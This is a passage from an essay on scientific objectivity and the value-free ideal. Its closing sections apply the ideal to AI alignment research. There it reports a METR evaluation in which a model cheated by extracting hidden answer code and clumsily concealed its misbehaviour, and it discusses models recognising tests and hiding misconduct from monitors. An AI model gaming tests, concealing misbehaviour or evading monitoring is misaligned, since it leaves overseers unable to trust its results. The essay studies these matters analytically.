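Critics ask whether class, race and gender affect theories in physics, and whether people without training should have as much authority as scientists. According to the encyclopedia, there is also no guarantee that more democratic science would produce more reliable theories. These objections have less force when the subject is people's own lives. The cleaners' position gave them a reason to mention the drums, and the toxicologists can check whether they were right by measuring the air at night. Harding's recommendation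 is easier to defend as advice on where to look than as a claim that some groups' judgments deserve more weight.

In 2020, Inkeri Koskinen proposed an account of what the different kinds of objectivity have in common. Douglas had suggested that to call something objective is to endorse it and tell others to trust it. Koskinen replaced trust with reliance, since people can rely on a thermometer or a statistical procedure without trusting it as they would a friend. In her account, people who call something objective rely on it because they believe that somebody has averted important epistemic risks, or risks of error, caused by human imperfections as knowers. Blinding averts the risk that a pathologist sees what she hopes to see, and open criticism averts the risk that a whole field overlooks a shared assumption.

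Hoyningen-Huene (2023), in *Objectivity, Value-Free Science, and Inductive Risk*, objects that reliance cannot be what unites the senses of objectivity. We can rely on a person who always keeps promises, but it would be odd to call her objective for that reason. Koskinen, however, limits objectivity to reliance that rests on averted risks, and those risks include the distortions that Hoyningen-Huene's own definition rules out. Koskinen's account also explains why a community needs several safeguards. Blinding the pathologists does not correct a shared belief that factory workers drink, and debating that belief does not stop a pathologist from misreading slides.

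### One data set, many teams

If people with different values make different assumptions, their values should sometimes show in their results. Researchers have tested this by giving the same data to many teams.

Silberzahn and colleagues (2018) asked 29 teams, with 61 analysts, whether football referees are more likely to give red cards to dark-skinned players than to light-skinned ones. The teams' estimated odds ratios ran from 0.89 to 2.93, with a median of 1.31. If light-skinned players received 4 red cards in every 1,000 appearances, dark-skinned players would receive about 3.6 by the lowest estimate, 5.2 by the median and 11.6 by the highest. Twenty of the 29 teams found a statistically significant bias against dark-skinned players.

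The teams chose 21 different combinations of covariates, the other factors that an analysis allows for, such as a player's position. *Many Analysts, One Data Set* reports that neither the analysts' prior beliefs about the answer nor their expertise readily explained why the results differed. Before submitting final results, the teams commented on one another's methods and could revise their own. Their results still differed after this single round of criticism, although the teams were not required to agree.

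Auspurg and Brüderl (2021), in *Has the Credibility of the Social Sciences Been Credibly Destroyed?*, attribute the teams' disagreement to an unclear research question. It could mean "Do dark-skinned players get more red cards?" or "Do referees punish a dark-skinned player more harshly for the same foul?" Only a team asking the second needs to adjust for position, because defenders commit different fouls from strikers. When Auspurg and Brüderl fixed the question and reanalysed the data, the results fell within a narrow range. If they are right, much of the disagreement came from the choice of question, and the value-free ideal allows values to influence that choice.

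Breznau, Rinke, Wuttke and colleagues (2022), in *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis*, ran a larger experiment on a more political question, whether immigration reduces public support for social policies. They recruited 161 researchers in 73 teams. Every team first reproduced a published study that had found no effect, then designed its own analysis of the same international surveys. The estimates ranged from strongly negative to strongly positive, and no two teams made the same set of major decisions. The researchers' expertise and prior beliefs barely predicted the results. Even after the organisers coded every decision they could identify, more than 95% of the variation in the estimates remained unexplained.

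A 2023 review, *The replication crisis has led to positive structural, procedural, and community changes*, takes the experiment to show that researchers may disagree widely even when they want to be accurate and have no incentive to reach a particular answer. The organisers did not conclude that the researchers were biased. The review also describes a similar experiment in which 70 teams tested nine hypotheses on the same set of brain scans, and no two teams prepared the data in the same way.

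Engzell (2023), in *A universe of uncertainty hiding in plain sight*, thinks that distrusting social science because of the immigration study would be an overreaction. The teams could choose among six areas of policy, from housing to pensions, and could measure immigration by the number of immigrants in a country or the number arriving each year. They were therefore testing several hypotheses, and different answers could all be correct. Breznau and Rinke (2023), in *Reply to Engzell*, answer that they wanted to see how results vary in a common situation, where researchers have a hypothesis and data that seem suitable for testing it, rather than to find the best test. Both points can be right, but Engzell's makes it harder to treat the spread of results as a measure of error.

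### Did the researchers' politics matter?

Before the analysis began, the organisers asked the researchers whether immigration laws should be tougher or more relaxed. Borjas and Breznau (2026), in *Ideological bias in the production of research findings*, used the answers to compare 1,253 estimates from 71 of the teams. They also used scores that other participants gave each team's method without seeing the team's results.

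| Teams' view of immigration | Teams | Average estimated effect on support for social policies | Average score for method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable | 31 | 0.014 | −0.33 |
| Moderate | 31 | −0.008 | 0.35 |
| Unfavourable | 9 | −0.019 | 0.03 |

Most estimates were close to zero, and the averages differed little, but the extremes differed more. Of the estimates by teams with an unfavourable view, 11.9% were negative and statistically significant, compared with 2.8% of those by teams with a favourable view. When Borjas and Breznau allowed for the teams' academic disciplines, experience and size, the gap between the two groups grew from 0.033 to 0.085. Five design decisions, such as how to measure immigration and which countries to include, accounted for about two-thirds of this gap.

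The 2022 study missed the pattern, they argue, because it compared researchers' views while holding the design of their analyses fixed. If impatient drivers have more accidents because they drive faster, an analyst who compares only drivers travelling at the same speed will find that impatience makes no difference. Likewise, if researchers' politics affect their results through their choice of design, an analysis that holds the design fixed will hide the effect.

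Borjas and Breznau acknowledge several weaknesses. The experiment was not designed to test for political bias, and only nine teams had an unfavourable view of immigration. Some researchers may have hidden such a view because the organisers would see their answers. The data also do not show whether anyone tried several designs and kept the one whose result they liked best.

Auspurg and Brüderl (2026) also reanalysed this study, in *Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Finding*. They report that Borjas and Breznau's coding of disciplines effectively excluded 80 estimates, from four teams, that contradicted the claim of bias. When they changed the coding, the effect of ideology was no longer statistically significant. It also disappeared when they defined and weighted the results as the 2022 study had. According to the blog post *No evidence of ideological bias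 in immigration research*, they found a significant effect in only 3 of 84 versions of the analysis. Borjas and Breznau had run 883 versions and found an effect, by a laxer standard of significance, in 88% of them. Each side decided which versions were reasonable, so neither count can settle the dispute.

In *A Lack of Robustness in Robustness Checking from Auspurg and Brüderl* (2026), Borjas and Breznau call the claim of a coding error false and see no reason to correct their conclusions. In a preprint of the reply, they add that their critics have re-examined more than ten studies and found every one fragile, which they say suggests that the critics are biased. This is weak evidence of bias because people tend to re-examine studies they already doubt, and biased critics can still be right about four missing teams.

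*The new rule in economics* (2026), a post on the blog Statistical Modeling, Causal Inference, and Social Science, mocks the standard of significance used in the exchange. The usual threshold is a p-value of 0.05, but the original paper marked results as significant at 0.10, and a table in the reply went up to 0.20. The original paper's main comparison met the usual threshold, but only with the disputed coding.

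A reader who commented on *No evidence of ideological bias in immigration research* noted that a libertarian might support immigration because she hopes it will weaken support for the welfare state. So nobody can tell which result would please a researcher just from her views on immigration laws.

Together, the experiments show that competent researchers can reach different answers from the same data, but they do not show that politics is an important reason. Even in Borjas and Breznau's main analysis, ideology, discipline, experience and team size together explain only about 7% of the variation. Recruiting people with different politics would therefore not remove most of this disagreement. A community would also need people trained in different methods, and readers who wait for several analyses before they believe one. Similarly, Jeremy Freese and David Peterson use the term "statistical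 objectivity" for objectivity that belongs to a collection of studies rather than to any single one. However, combining studies does not help if they all share a mistaken assumption.

### Racists and paid doubters

One objection to the view that diversity helps is that a community might then seem to need racists, since they also bring a different perspective. Intemann raises a version of this objection, complaining that anti-feminists would contribute as much diversity as feminists. One answer distinguishes claims from conduct. If a geneticist claims that one ethnic group is innately less intelligent, colleagues can test the claim by shared standards. If he also ignores colleagues because they belong to that group, he violates the equality condition, and the community can act against him without banning the claim.

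A further question is whether a community should actively recruit scientists with racist views. Intemann suggested in 2010 that feminists should want a diversity of social positions more than a diversity of values. People harmed by a racist assumption are especially likely to notice it, whereas racist views have seldom lacked supporters in the history of science. Kitcher argued in *Science, Truth, and Democracy* that where many people already believe a group is inferior, they will exaggerate weak evidence for that belief, so even careful studies may harm the group. He thought that scientists may then have a duty not to pursue the question. A defender of the value-free ideal can agree with him, since this concerns which questions to ask.

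Doubt that a sponsor pays for is harder to deal with because it can look like good science. From 1954, American tobacco companies funded research through a committee that stressed possible causes of lung cancer other than smoking. A 1969 memo from one of the companies, Brown & Williamson, contains the line "Doubt is our product". Many of the scientists the companies funded were well qualified, and some did sound work, so the equality condition seems to give them a right to be heard.

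Longino's other conditions give colleagues some protection. If uptake applies to critics too, a scientist who repeats an objection for years without responding to the answers is no longer taking part in the discussion. But Intemann and de Melo-Martín argued in 2014 that such limits are unreliable. Industry scientists can say that they accept the shared standards and that the majority refuses to listen. A stricter test of expertise would also exclude people such as patients and farmers, whose criticism may be valuable.

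Justin Biddle and Anna Leuschner proposed a narrower test in 2015. They argued that dissent harms science when four conditions hold: wrongly rejecting the hypothesis under attack would probably have severe consequences for the public; the dissenting research breaks established standards; it treats risks to producers as more important than risks to the public; and the two kinds of risk fall largely on different people. The industry studies of bisphenol A that left out the control group arguably meet all four. The test does not require proof of bad faith, though people can still disagree about which standards are established.

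De Melo-Martín and Intemann replied in *The Fight Against Doubt* (2018) that efforts to single out bad dissent may silence good dissent, and that it is better to make scientific institutions worthy of trust. The case of the heart drugs supports their caution. By the 1980s, the industry-funded researchers had set the usual standard, and those who insisted on counting deaths were the dissenters. A community that had used established standards to silence them would have protected a practice that killed patients. It seems safer to require scientists to answer each new objection once, and to let them refer back to that answer when somebody repeats the objection.

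### One funder and no police

A field could include men and women of every political view and still depend on one company for money. In Holman and Bruner's simulations of drug research, company funding skewed the field only if researchers used different methods, because otherwise the company had nothing to choose between. Diversity can therefore help a funder who wants a particular answer. A view that prevails through economic power violates Longino's equality condition, but the simulated researchers treated one another as equals and shared all their results, and the field still went wrong. Her account needs a further condition, that no single interest pays for most of the research.

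It is also unclear who should enforce the conditions. Journal editors, funders and universities control most of the venues, but they hold the power that the equality condition is meant to limit. A government office with authority over all of them would be worse, as the Soviet case shows. Longino does not propose an enforcer, and treats the conditions as standards for judging communities, which can meet them to varying degrees.

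Some rules need little supervision. With registered reports, journals decide whether to publish a study from its question and design, before anyone has collected data, so editors cannot reject it because they dislike the result. If researchers publish their data, anyone can check their analysis. Auspurg and Brüderl could recheck the immigration study partly because its organisers had published their data, and the Institute for Replication published their criticism and the reply in the same series. The two sides still disagreed about which analyses were reasonable, and Borjas and Breznau conceded nothing. No rule can force uptake of criticism, but in Longino's account it is the community that has to respond, and other social scientists can take the criticism into account even if Borjas and Breznau never do.

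### A replacement for the ideal, or another way to reach its goals

Longino rejects the value-free ideal as a description of good reasoning because she thinks value-laden assumptions are unavoidable. Yet her conditions for objectivity serve some of the ideal's purposes. If a finding has survived criticism from a trade unionist and a factory owner, neither has much reason to think that it merely reflects the other's wishes. According to the encyclopedia, feminist epistemology of this kind is compatible in principle with traditional views of objectivity, whereas standpoint theorists reject neutrality and impartiality. Menon and Stegenga's version of the ideal also depends on critics with different values.

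The two approaches differ over value judgments that survive discussion. Suppose toxicologists debate borderline slides openly, hear every objection and agree to count them as tumours to protect the public. Longino could call their practice objective. A defender of the ideal would tell them to keep looking for a better stain, because a value still affects the count. That advice is useful even after a fair discussion, because a better stain would also improve the count for people who took no part in it.

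Longino's conditions describe how to organise a field, but give little guidance to a pathologist alone with a slide. She has to decide what to write down, and her colleagues can criticise the decision only if she records it honestly. Uptake of criticism requires scientists who will give up a conclusion they like when the evidence goes against it. A community that met all four conditions could correct many individual failures, but it would have no reliable evidence to work with if most of its members let their preferences override the evidence.

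## Whether the ideal applies to engineering and design

Much research in engineering, medicine and agriculture aims to make something work. A chemist developing a better stain for pathologists, for example, studies how dyes bind to liver cells only as a step towards that goal. The value-free ideal seems to fit such research badly because judging a stain, unlike describing a liver, requires knowing what people want it for.

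In *The Sciences of the Artificial* (1969), the American economist and computer scientist Herbert Simon treated engineering and design research as a separate kind of science. Physicists and biologists study how things are, while the sciences of the artificial, or design sciences, concern how things ought to be "in order to attain goals, and to function". Values therefore seem to be part of the content of these sciences, not just of the choice of what to study.

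### "If you want A, do X"

The Finnish philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright discussed this kind of "ought" in 1963. He called sentences such as "If you want to make the hut habitable, you must heat it" technical norms, and was unsure whether they could be true or false. Ilkka Niiniluoto, another Finnish philosopher, thinks they can, and regards them as the typical results of design science. In the general form he gives, a person who wants A and believes she is in situation B ought to do X. The norm is true if X brings about A in B. Whether heating makes a hut habitable depends on temperatures and human bodies, and a researcher can find out even if she doesn't care who lives there. So the norm contains a value, but nobody has to share it to justify the norm. Weber's economist gave ministers the same kind of advice.

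Zwart, Franssen and Kroes (2018), in *Practical Inference*, point out that Niiniluoto does not explain how a fact about heating a hut can make it true that someone must heat it. They supply an explanation using a logic of actions, in which they read "she wants a habitable hut" as "she puts herself under an obligation to make the hut habitable". If every series of actions that would make the hut habitable includes heating it, her obligation implies an obligation to heat it. The step is valid, but it depends on reading a want as an obligation. Someone may want a warm hut and also want to save her firewood, and then no obligation to heat the hut follows until she has decided which matters more.

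Niiniluoto also allows norms in which X is only one way of achieving A, or only makes A more likely. These are more common in engineering than norms in which X is necessary, and they can be true and still give bad advice. For example, setting fire to the hut would heat it, but the owner wants other things besides warmth, and the norm leaves them out. A technical norm is a good guide only if A includes everything that matters to the person using it, and as Weber noted, people's ends are seldom that definite.

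### A footbridge and three claims

Suppose a town council asks engineers for a footbridge whose deck hangs from steel rods. The engineers calculate that the densest crowd they expect would put 100 kilonewtons, about the weight of ten tonnes, on each rod. The steel starts to stretch permanently at 350 newtons per square millimetre, so each rod needs a cross-section of at least 100,000/350, or about 286 square millimetres. That means a diameter of about 19 millimetres. But the specification includes a safety factor of 2, which requires each rod to hold twice the expected load, so the engineers choose rods 27 millimetres thick, which contain twice as much steel.

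An engineer who says that the rods are strong enough may be making any of three claims. The causal claim is that a 27-millimetre rod of this steel can hold 200 kilonewtons without stretching permanently. She can test this by pulling rods apart in a machine, even if she thinks the town should have built a clinic instead. Because steel varies from rod to rod, she must also choose how cautious to be. European building codes generally define a material's strength as the value that 95% of samples would exceed, and she cannot use metallurgy to show that 95% is a better choice than 99%. But if she states the percentage as part of the claim, she needs only evidence to support it.

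The compliance claim is that the rods on this particular bridge meet the specification. Testing a rod to breaking point destroys it, so an inspector tests only a sample. If 5% of the factory's rods were too weak, a random sample of 59 would include at least one weak rod about 95% of the time. If only 1% were too weak, he would need a sample of 299 for the same chance of finding one. How many he should test depends partly on how bad it would be to miss a weak rod, as in Rudner's example of the toxic drug. The inspector has to make this judgment himself unless the specification fixes the sample size, in which case the people who wrote it have already made it.

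No machine can test the adequacy claim, which is that the specification is good enough. Lowering the safety factor to 1.5 would save a quarter of the steel but leave less margin for rust, bad workmanship or an unusually large crowd. Deciding whether the saving is worth the added risk requires a judgment about money and lives.

The adequacy claim also has a factual part. London's Millennium Bridge was strong enough to carry the crowds when it opened in June 2000, but it swayed slightly sideways as people walked. They adjusted their steps to keep their balance, which made it sway more. The bridge closed after two days and reopened in 2002 with devices to damp the motion. The design standards of the time did not cover this effect. The specification was inadequate because it did not account for how a crowd would behave, not because of a lack of concern for pedestrians. How much sway pedestrians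 should have to tolerate is still a value judgment.

### Aims from outside

Niiniluoto thinks the ideal can survive in the design sciences, where clients or citizens supply the aim and researchers find out how to achieve it. In his example, the Governor of Mauritius asked Richard Titmuss, a professor at the London School of Economics, in 1960 how to control the island's population. Titmuss recommended social security, so that people would not need so many children. Someone who thought that a colonial governor should not influence family size could still agree that Titmuss was right about the means.

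This works well for the causal claim about the rods, and for the compliance claim if the specification says how to test it. It works less well for the adequacy claim, because clients seldom state their aims completely. The council, for example, asks for a safe bridge and relies on its engineers to know that bridges can sway.

Engineers also influence what the client treats as fixed. Niiniluoto notes that people may disagree about a policy because some accept the current situation and others want to change it. The council could limit the number of people on the bridge instead of paying for thicker rods. An engineer who never mentions this option narrows the council's choice, even if everything she says about steel is true.

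These difficulties are about what the town should build, so they do not refute the ideal, but they limit what an engineer who follows it can report. She can say that the rods will hold twice the weight of the densest expected crowd, but if she calls the bridge safe, she also has to say by what standard.

### When aims shape the tests

Some critics object that aims also affect which methods scientists should use. Elliott and Daniel McKaughan made this argument in 2014 about ways of assessing the risks of chemicals. Regulators need accurate results, but they also need them soon and in a standard form. Elliott explains that the aims argument differs from the argument from inductive risk because it relies on the non-epistemic goals of the research itself, not on scientists' general duties.

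Suppose an agency has 100 unexamined chemicals. In a year its staff can do either ten full assessments, each with a 95% chance of being right, or 100 quick ones, each with an 85% chance. The full method would give about ten correct results and leave 90 chemicals unexamined. The quick method would give about 85 correct results and 15 wrong ones. The agency may reasonably prefer the quick method, even though each result is less likely to be right.

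Intemann argued in 2015 that climate scientists face similar choices. The model that best predicts local rainfall may be less accurate about global temperature, and which model they should prefer depends on what society needs. According to Varghese's *Epistemic Priority or Aims of Research?*, Intemann considers a value's influence legitimate if it promotes research aims that have democratic support.

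If a test does not reflect the right aim, a medical device can pass it despite being less accurate for some patients. A pulse oximeter is a clip that estimates the oxygen in a patient's blood by shining light through a fingertip. American regulators long judged its accuracy by an average error over all the test volunteers, and required few of them to have dark skin. Suppose the readings are off by 2 percentage points for 85% of volunteers, and by 5 points for the 15% with the darkest skin. The usual average, the square root of the mean squared error, is then about 2.7 points, so the device passes if the limit is 3.

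In 2020 Michael Sjoding and colleagues compared oximeter readings with blood samples from hospital patients. When the oximeter showed 92% to 96%, the true oxygen level was dangerously low (below 88%) in about 12% of measurements for Black patients and 4% for white patients. A manufacturer could truthfully say that its device met the specification, but the specification was not good enough for everyone who would rely on the device.

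A defender of the ideal can accept all of these examples by making the aim part of the question. She can ask whether the error is below 3 points for each group of patients, then answer without letting her values affect the result. Likewise, if the agency wants to classify as many chemicals correctly as it can this year, arithmetic shows that it should use the quick method.

In 2022 Lusk and Elliott proposed a general account of scientific assessment in which scientists judge whether a model, method or hypothesis is adequate for a purpose. The purpose may require speed or ease of use as well as accuracy. They hope their account will partly reconcile the ideal's critics with its defenders. It might, because once somebody has stated what the purpose requires, scientists can largely determine empirically whether a method meets those requirements.

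Defenders of the ideal will still object when critics apply the account to hypotheses. A quick assessment may be good enough for restricting a solvent, but this does not make it more likely that the solvent causes cancer. Manuela Fernández Pinto and Dan Hicks went further in 2019, arguing, by Elliott's account, that regulatory scientists may interpret ambiguous data in ways that support aims such as protecting health. This is more than choosing a suitable method, and the ideal forbids it. If toxicologists do it anyway, they should at least report which results were ambiguous and how they interpreted them.

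### Could a town vote to hide the evidence?

Steel objected in 2017 that the aims argument permits corruption. He used Henrik Ibsen's play *An Enemy of the People*, in which a scientist finds that the baths his town depends on are harmful, and the townspeople silence him. Most of them want the baths to stay open, and if a non-epistemic aim can be as important as finding the truth, it is hard to say what they did wrong. Steel's real-world example was Merck, which designed and interpreted studies of its painkiller Vioxx in questionable ways while seeking approval for the drug.

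Lusk and Elliott (2024), in *Against global aims for science*, answer that nobody has shown that all of science has a common aim that limits the aims of particular projects. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen compared science to chess, where the aim is checkmate whatever the players' motives. But chess has clear rules, whereas people disagree about what counts as success in science. Lusk and Elliott therefore look for other ways to condemn the townspeople.

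They argue that a research project usually has several aims, and that accuracy is normally one of them. Keeping the baths open no matter what is also self-defeating, because visitors will stay away if nobody has shown that the water is safe. And if the town claims to be doing toxicology, others can judge it by the aims of toxicologists, who have to consider all the available evidence. Finally, honesty requires scientists who depart from their field's usual standards to make this unmistakably clear, and if they can't, they should probably not do the research.

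The argument that corruption defeats itself is the weakest of these, because it works only if people find out, and Vioxx was on the market for five years before Merck withdrew it. Honesty matters more, and it condemns both the townspeople and the firms that present their studies as ordinary clinical research while breaking its rules. But a defender of the ideal can say that requiring honesty brings back much of what the critics wanted to remove, since it forbids all scientists to misrepresent evidence, even for a good cause. Lusk and Elliott accept that the rule is universal, but regard it as an ethical rule rather than an aim of science.

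The two sides still disagree about openly lax research. Suppose the town publishes a study that tested the water only in January, when it was cleanest, and says that it chose January to protect its income. Lusk and Elliott would not forbid such work in principle, though they doubt that many people would do it. The town's openness limits the harm, since nobody who reads the whole study is misled. But the study shows nothing about the water in July, and a visitor who sees only the headline may not learn when the town did its tests.

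Steel's alternative is to let non-epistemic values choose only between methods or conclusions that epistemic values support equally well. This rule does not commit the agency to the slow method for assessing chemicals, even though the fast one is less accurate. Steel counts whatever promotes truth as an epistemic value, and 85 correct results promote it more than ten. The rule is stricter when the town wants to test only in January, since a full year of tests would clearly give better evidence.

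### Whether tools have values

Engineers' products might also have values of their own. In *Technology and Normativity* (2006), van de Poel and Kroes describe a growing interest in the view that artefacts are not just passive means to people's ends. They have also argued that sea dikes embody the value of safety because people build them for that purpose.

Joseph Pitt disagrees. He argues that tools are neither good nor bad, and that only the ways people use them can be. A knife, for example, can be used to kill someone or to prepare a meal. Philosophers of technology call this claim the "value-neutrality thesis", a name also used for the value-free ideal of science.

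Langdon Winner's standard example against the view that designed objects contain no values is a set of overpasses on Long Island that are too low for buses. Robert Moses had them built, and according to his biography he made them low deliberately, which kept poor and Black people, who mostly travelled by bus, away from Jones Beach. The sociologist Bernward Joerges later pointed out that buses were not allowed on those parkways anyway, which casts doubt on the story. Joseph Pitt answers such examples by saying that a drawing of the overpass shows steel and a height, but no value.

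The dispute over whether artifacts can embody values matters less to the value-free ideal than it may seem. Even if Robert Moses's overpasses are unjust, an engineer can measure their height impartially. A low overpass also keeps out tall buses whatever its designer intended, so a town that cares about bus passengers has to consider them before it builds, whether or not it thinks an overpass can embody values.

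Scientific instruments are a harder case, because scientists get their evidence from them. Karakas and Tuboly argue in *Materializing values* that every instrument necessarily combines epistemic and non-epistemic values, because its makers have to think about cost, materials and users as well as accuracy. New microscopes that freeze specimens instead of fixing them with chemicals cost between half a million and several million euros, so scientists need money or good connections to use one. Cheap glass test tubes allowed amateurs to do experiments in the nineteenth century. These examples show that the cost of an instrument affects who can investigate and what they investigate, but not that it affects what the instrument records.

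The pulse oximeter is a better example for Karakas and Tuboly's argument, since its makers' choice of volunteers affected its readings. Karakas and Tuboly cite the sociologist Trevor Pinch, who called instruments "black boxes" because scientists use them without thinking about the disputes behind their design. A doctor who compared Black and white patients by oximeter alone could follow the value-free ideal and still conclude that the Black patients had more oxygen in their blood than they did. She would find the mistake by comparing the readings with blood samples, but she would first need a reason to doubt the device.

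## What a defensible ideal would ask of alignment research

Alignment research tries to make AI systems pursue the goals and keep to the limits that people intend. It is part science and part engineering. Researchers run experiments to find out what a language model (the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude) does and why, and they also want to change what it does. Most of them want the field to achieve its aim, much as cancer researchers want fewer people to die of cancer.

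Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, points out that most AI researchers show what a system can do, whereas alignment researchers have to show what it will not do, even when provoked. Nobody can try every provocation, so the evidence is always incomplete, and a mistake could hurt many people. The argument from inductive risk therefore applies here at least as strongly as in toxicology.

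Alignment researchers can measure how often a model follows an instruction, but not whether that is often enough, just as the engineers could test a bridge's rods but not the claim that its specification was good enough. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (LaCroix, 2026) argues that people should ask whether a system is aligned enough, for whom, and what must be given up for it, instead of whether it is aligned in the abstract.

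"Aligned with human values" is also a mixed claim, since somebody has to say which values. Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, read 94 papers and found that most did not define values. Many relied on preferences instead, such as which of two answers a rater liked better. The finding is plausible, but the sample favoured it, because the papers were collected for citing four famous ones, all about training models on human feedback. Still, a researcher can avoid the problem by reporting, for example, that raters preferred the new model's answers 70% of the time, without claiming that the model is aligned with humanity.

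### How to score a model that cheats

METR, a non-profit organisation in Berkeley, measures how capable AI models are. One of its measures is the time horizon, the length of the software tasks that a model completes half the time, where length means the time a skilled person would need. In June 2026 METR (2026) tried to measure this for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. On some tasks the model exploited faults in the test instead of solving the problem. In one, it extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer. METR called this cheating, and detected it more often than in any public model it had tested with the same set-up. The result depended heavily on how METR scored those attempts:

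| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard rule) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | beyond what METR's tasks can reliably measure |

The pathologists who read the dioxin slides had a similar problem, but their three counts differed much less. The upper end of the middle interval is more than five years of full-time work.

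The right rule depends partly on the question being asked. A stolen answer is a failure if the question is whether the model could do a researcher's job. But if the question is whether it could get around the controls placed on it, the ability to find and exploit a fault is what matters. The value-free ideal lets values influence which question to ask, but it would forbid METR to choose a rule because that rule makes the model look alarming or harmless. METR reported all three results and said that none was a robust measurement.

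METR still concluded that the model was not far ahead of the best existing ones at software and research tasks. It relied on other test scores, supplied by OpenAI, and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. That inference depends on the background assumption that this model did not depart sharply from the trend. The assumption is reasonable, but the failed measurement might have checked it had it succeeded.

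Another inference in the same report depends even more on a background assumption. The model sometimes concealed its misbehaviour, but clumsily enough for people to notice. METR found this reassuring, because a company that catches such faults would probably also catch worse ones. METR said it might worry more if it saw much less misbehaviour in later models, because they might have learned to escape detection. Few observed incidents can therefore mean that a model misbehaves less or that it hides its misbehaviour better, depending on how good the monitoring is.

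This could become a view that no evidence can overturn. To prevent that, testers can check the monitoring, for example by planting known misbehaviour and counting how much of it the monitors catch. The planted cases would serve as a positive control, like the DES group in the bisphenol A studies, which showed whether the rats could respond at all.

### Acting on a danger that nobody has shown

In July 2025 OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which can carry out computer tasks for its user. OpenAI's safety rules rate a model "High" in biology if it could meaningfully help a novice create severe biological harm. In the product's safety report, OpenAI said it had no "definitive evidence" that the model could do this but would treat it as High as a precaution. It applied the same reasoning to a version of GPT-5. According to Fortune (2025), the extra safeguards included refusing prompts that might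 help someone make a weapon and sending suspicious requests to experts for review. One person quoted in the article said that releasing the model without such measures would have been "deeply irresponsible".

OpenAI was choosing which error to risk. If it adds the safeguards and the model is harmless, some biology students will get unhelpful refusals. If it doesn't add them and the model is dangerous, people may die. If the second error is 99 times as bad as the first, then by the threshold formula from the discussion of Rudner, OpenAI should add the safeguards as soon as the probability of danger exceeds 0.01.

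A strict defender of the value-free ideal can approve of OpenAI's wording. The company said that it lacked definitive evidence that the model was dangerous and said what it would do anyway, and concern for the public affected only the second statement. But "no definitive evidence" could describe a probability of 2% or 60%, and a rough figure would have been more informative. Outsiders also could not easily tell how well OpenAI had protected the model. A forum post, *ChatGPT Agent*, called the security standard in OpenAI's rules vague and said that a claim to have met it would be "basically unfalsifiable from the outside".

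### One bar for acting and another for asserting

The formula requires a higher probability when the hypothesis is "this system is safe". If wrongly accepting that hypothesis would be 9,999 times as bad as wrongly rejecting it, the company should release the system only when the probability that it is safe exceeds 9,999/10,000.

Testers will find it hard to reach a probability of 0.9999 that a system is safe. Suppose they start at 0.99, which is odds of 99 to 1. They need odds of 9,999 to 1, so their results must be 101 times as probable if the system is safe as if it is dangerous. Suppose a safe system always passes their test, while a dangerous one has a one in five chance of recognising the test and behaving well. A pass multiplies the odds by five, to 495 to 1, or a probability of about 0.998. Three independent passes would be enough. But a system that recognises one test will probably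 recognise similar ones, and in that case repeating the test adds almost no evidence. Such recognition is plausible, since METR observed GPT-5.6 Sol reasoning about the environment in which it was being tested.

Navaie goes further and says that a pass may be evidence that the system is deceiving its testers. That is true only if a deceptive system is more likely to pass than a safe one. This is possible, because a safe system sometimes makes innocent mistakes, but testers would have to show it.

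If the probability that the system is safe is 0.998, the company should hold it back. In units of the smaller harm, the expected harm is about 20 from releasing it and about 1 from holding it back. Yet a researcher who concluded from this decision that the system is dangerous would almost certainly be wrong. A researcher could just as easily make the opposite mistake. A probability of 0.998 would satisfy the usual standards of many sciences, so the researcher might write "the system is safe", and readers would take that as permission to release it.

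She can avoid both mistakes by stating the two bars separately. Her colleagues should know her bar for asserting something about the system, and it should not depend on whether the result is welcome. The bar for acting depends on what somebody plans to do. A team that wants to study the system on an isolated computer might need only a probability of 0.9. So she can report the tests, her probability and the ratio of harms at which the decision changes. Here, anyone who thinks a wrong release is more than about 500 times as bad as a needless delay should not release the system. Readers can then make that value judgment themselves.

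These figures are invented, and nobody could calculate real ones with much confidence. Aviation engineers aim for less than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. Navaie proposes no such number for alignment researchers because, he says, they have no comparable record of past failures. He asks only that evidence become stronger as the possible harm grows, which is close to Rudner's rule. But if somebody treats the harm as unlimited, the threshold becomes 1 and no evidence could be enough. The calculation also has to include the harm of holding a system back, such as the loss of a medicine it might have helped to find.

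Companies already set bars for acting when they choose early-warning thresholds, which should be low enough for them to react before the danger is serious. In August 2026 Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, published a report on the risks of AI systems automating AI research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risks from the models of 15 July were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. The two judgments are consistent because an early-warning threshold can be crossed while the risk is still low, so a reader who remembered only "low risk" would miss a possible reason to act.

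### A company that measures itself

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, is meant to show the public how much of the company's research AI now does. Raj's *AI is now building AI* explains the scale, which runs from no AI involvement to AI working without human involvement. At the second-highest level, where AI "leads", it does most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. The share of work at that level rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August.

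Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Anthropic drew on internal work records, including Slack messages, and said its own models had made the ratings. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledged the risk of having AI evaluate AI-generated work and the lack of standard methods.

Somebody also had to decide how to divide the work into tasks and how much weight to give each one. If AI leads nine one-hour repairs and a person leads one 91-hour design project, AI leads 90% of the tasks but only 9% of the hours. Anthropic's figure for safety work, about 6% of the computing power it used for AI research in one week of July, similarly depends on somebody's decision about which projects count as safety work.

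It is hard to guess which way the company's interests would push such figures. A high share of AI-led work may impress investors, and the company was preparing to sell shares to the public, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). A high share also supports the chief executive's argument that the industry should slow down, while a low share might reassure regulators. Readers would therefore learn more from a second set of ratings by people outside the company than from speculating about motives.

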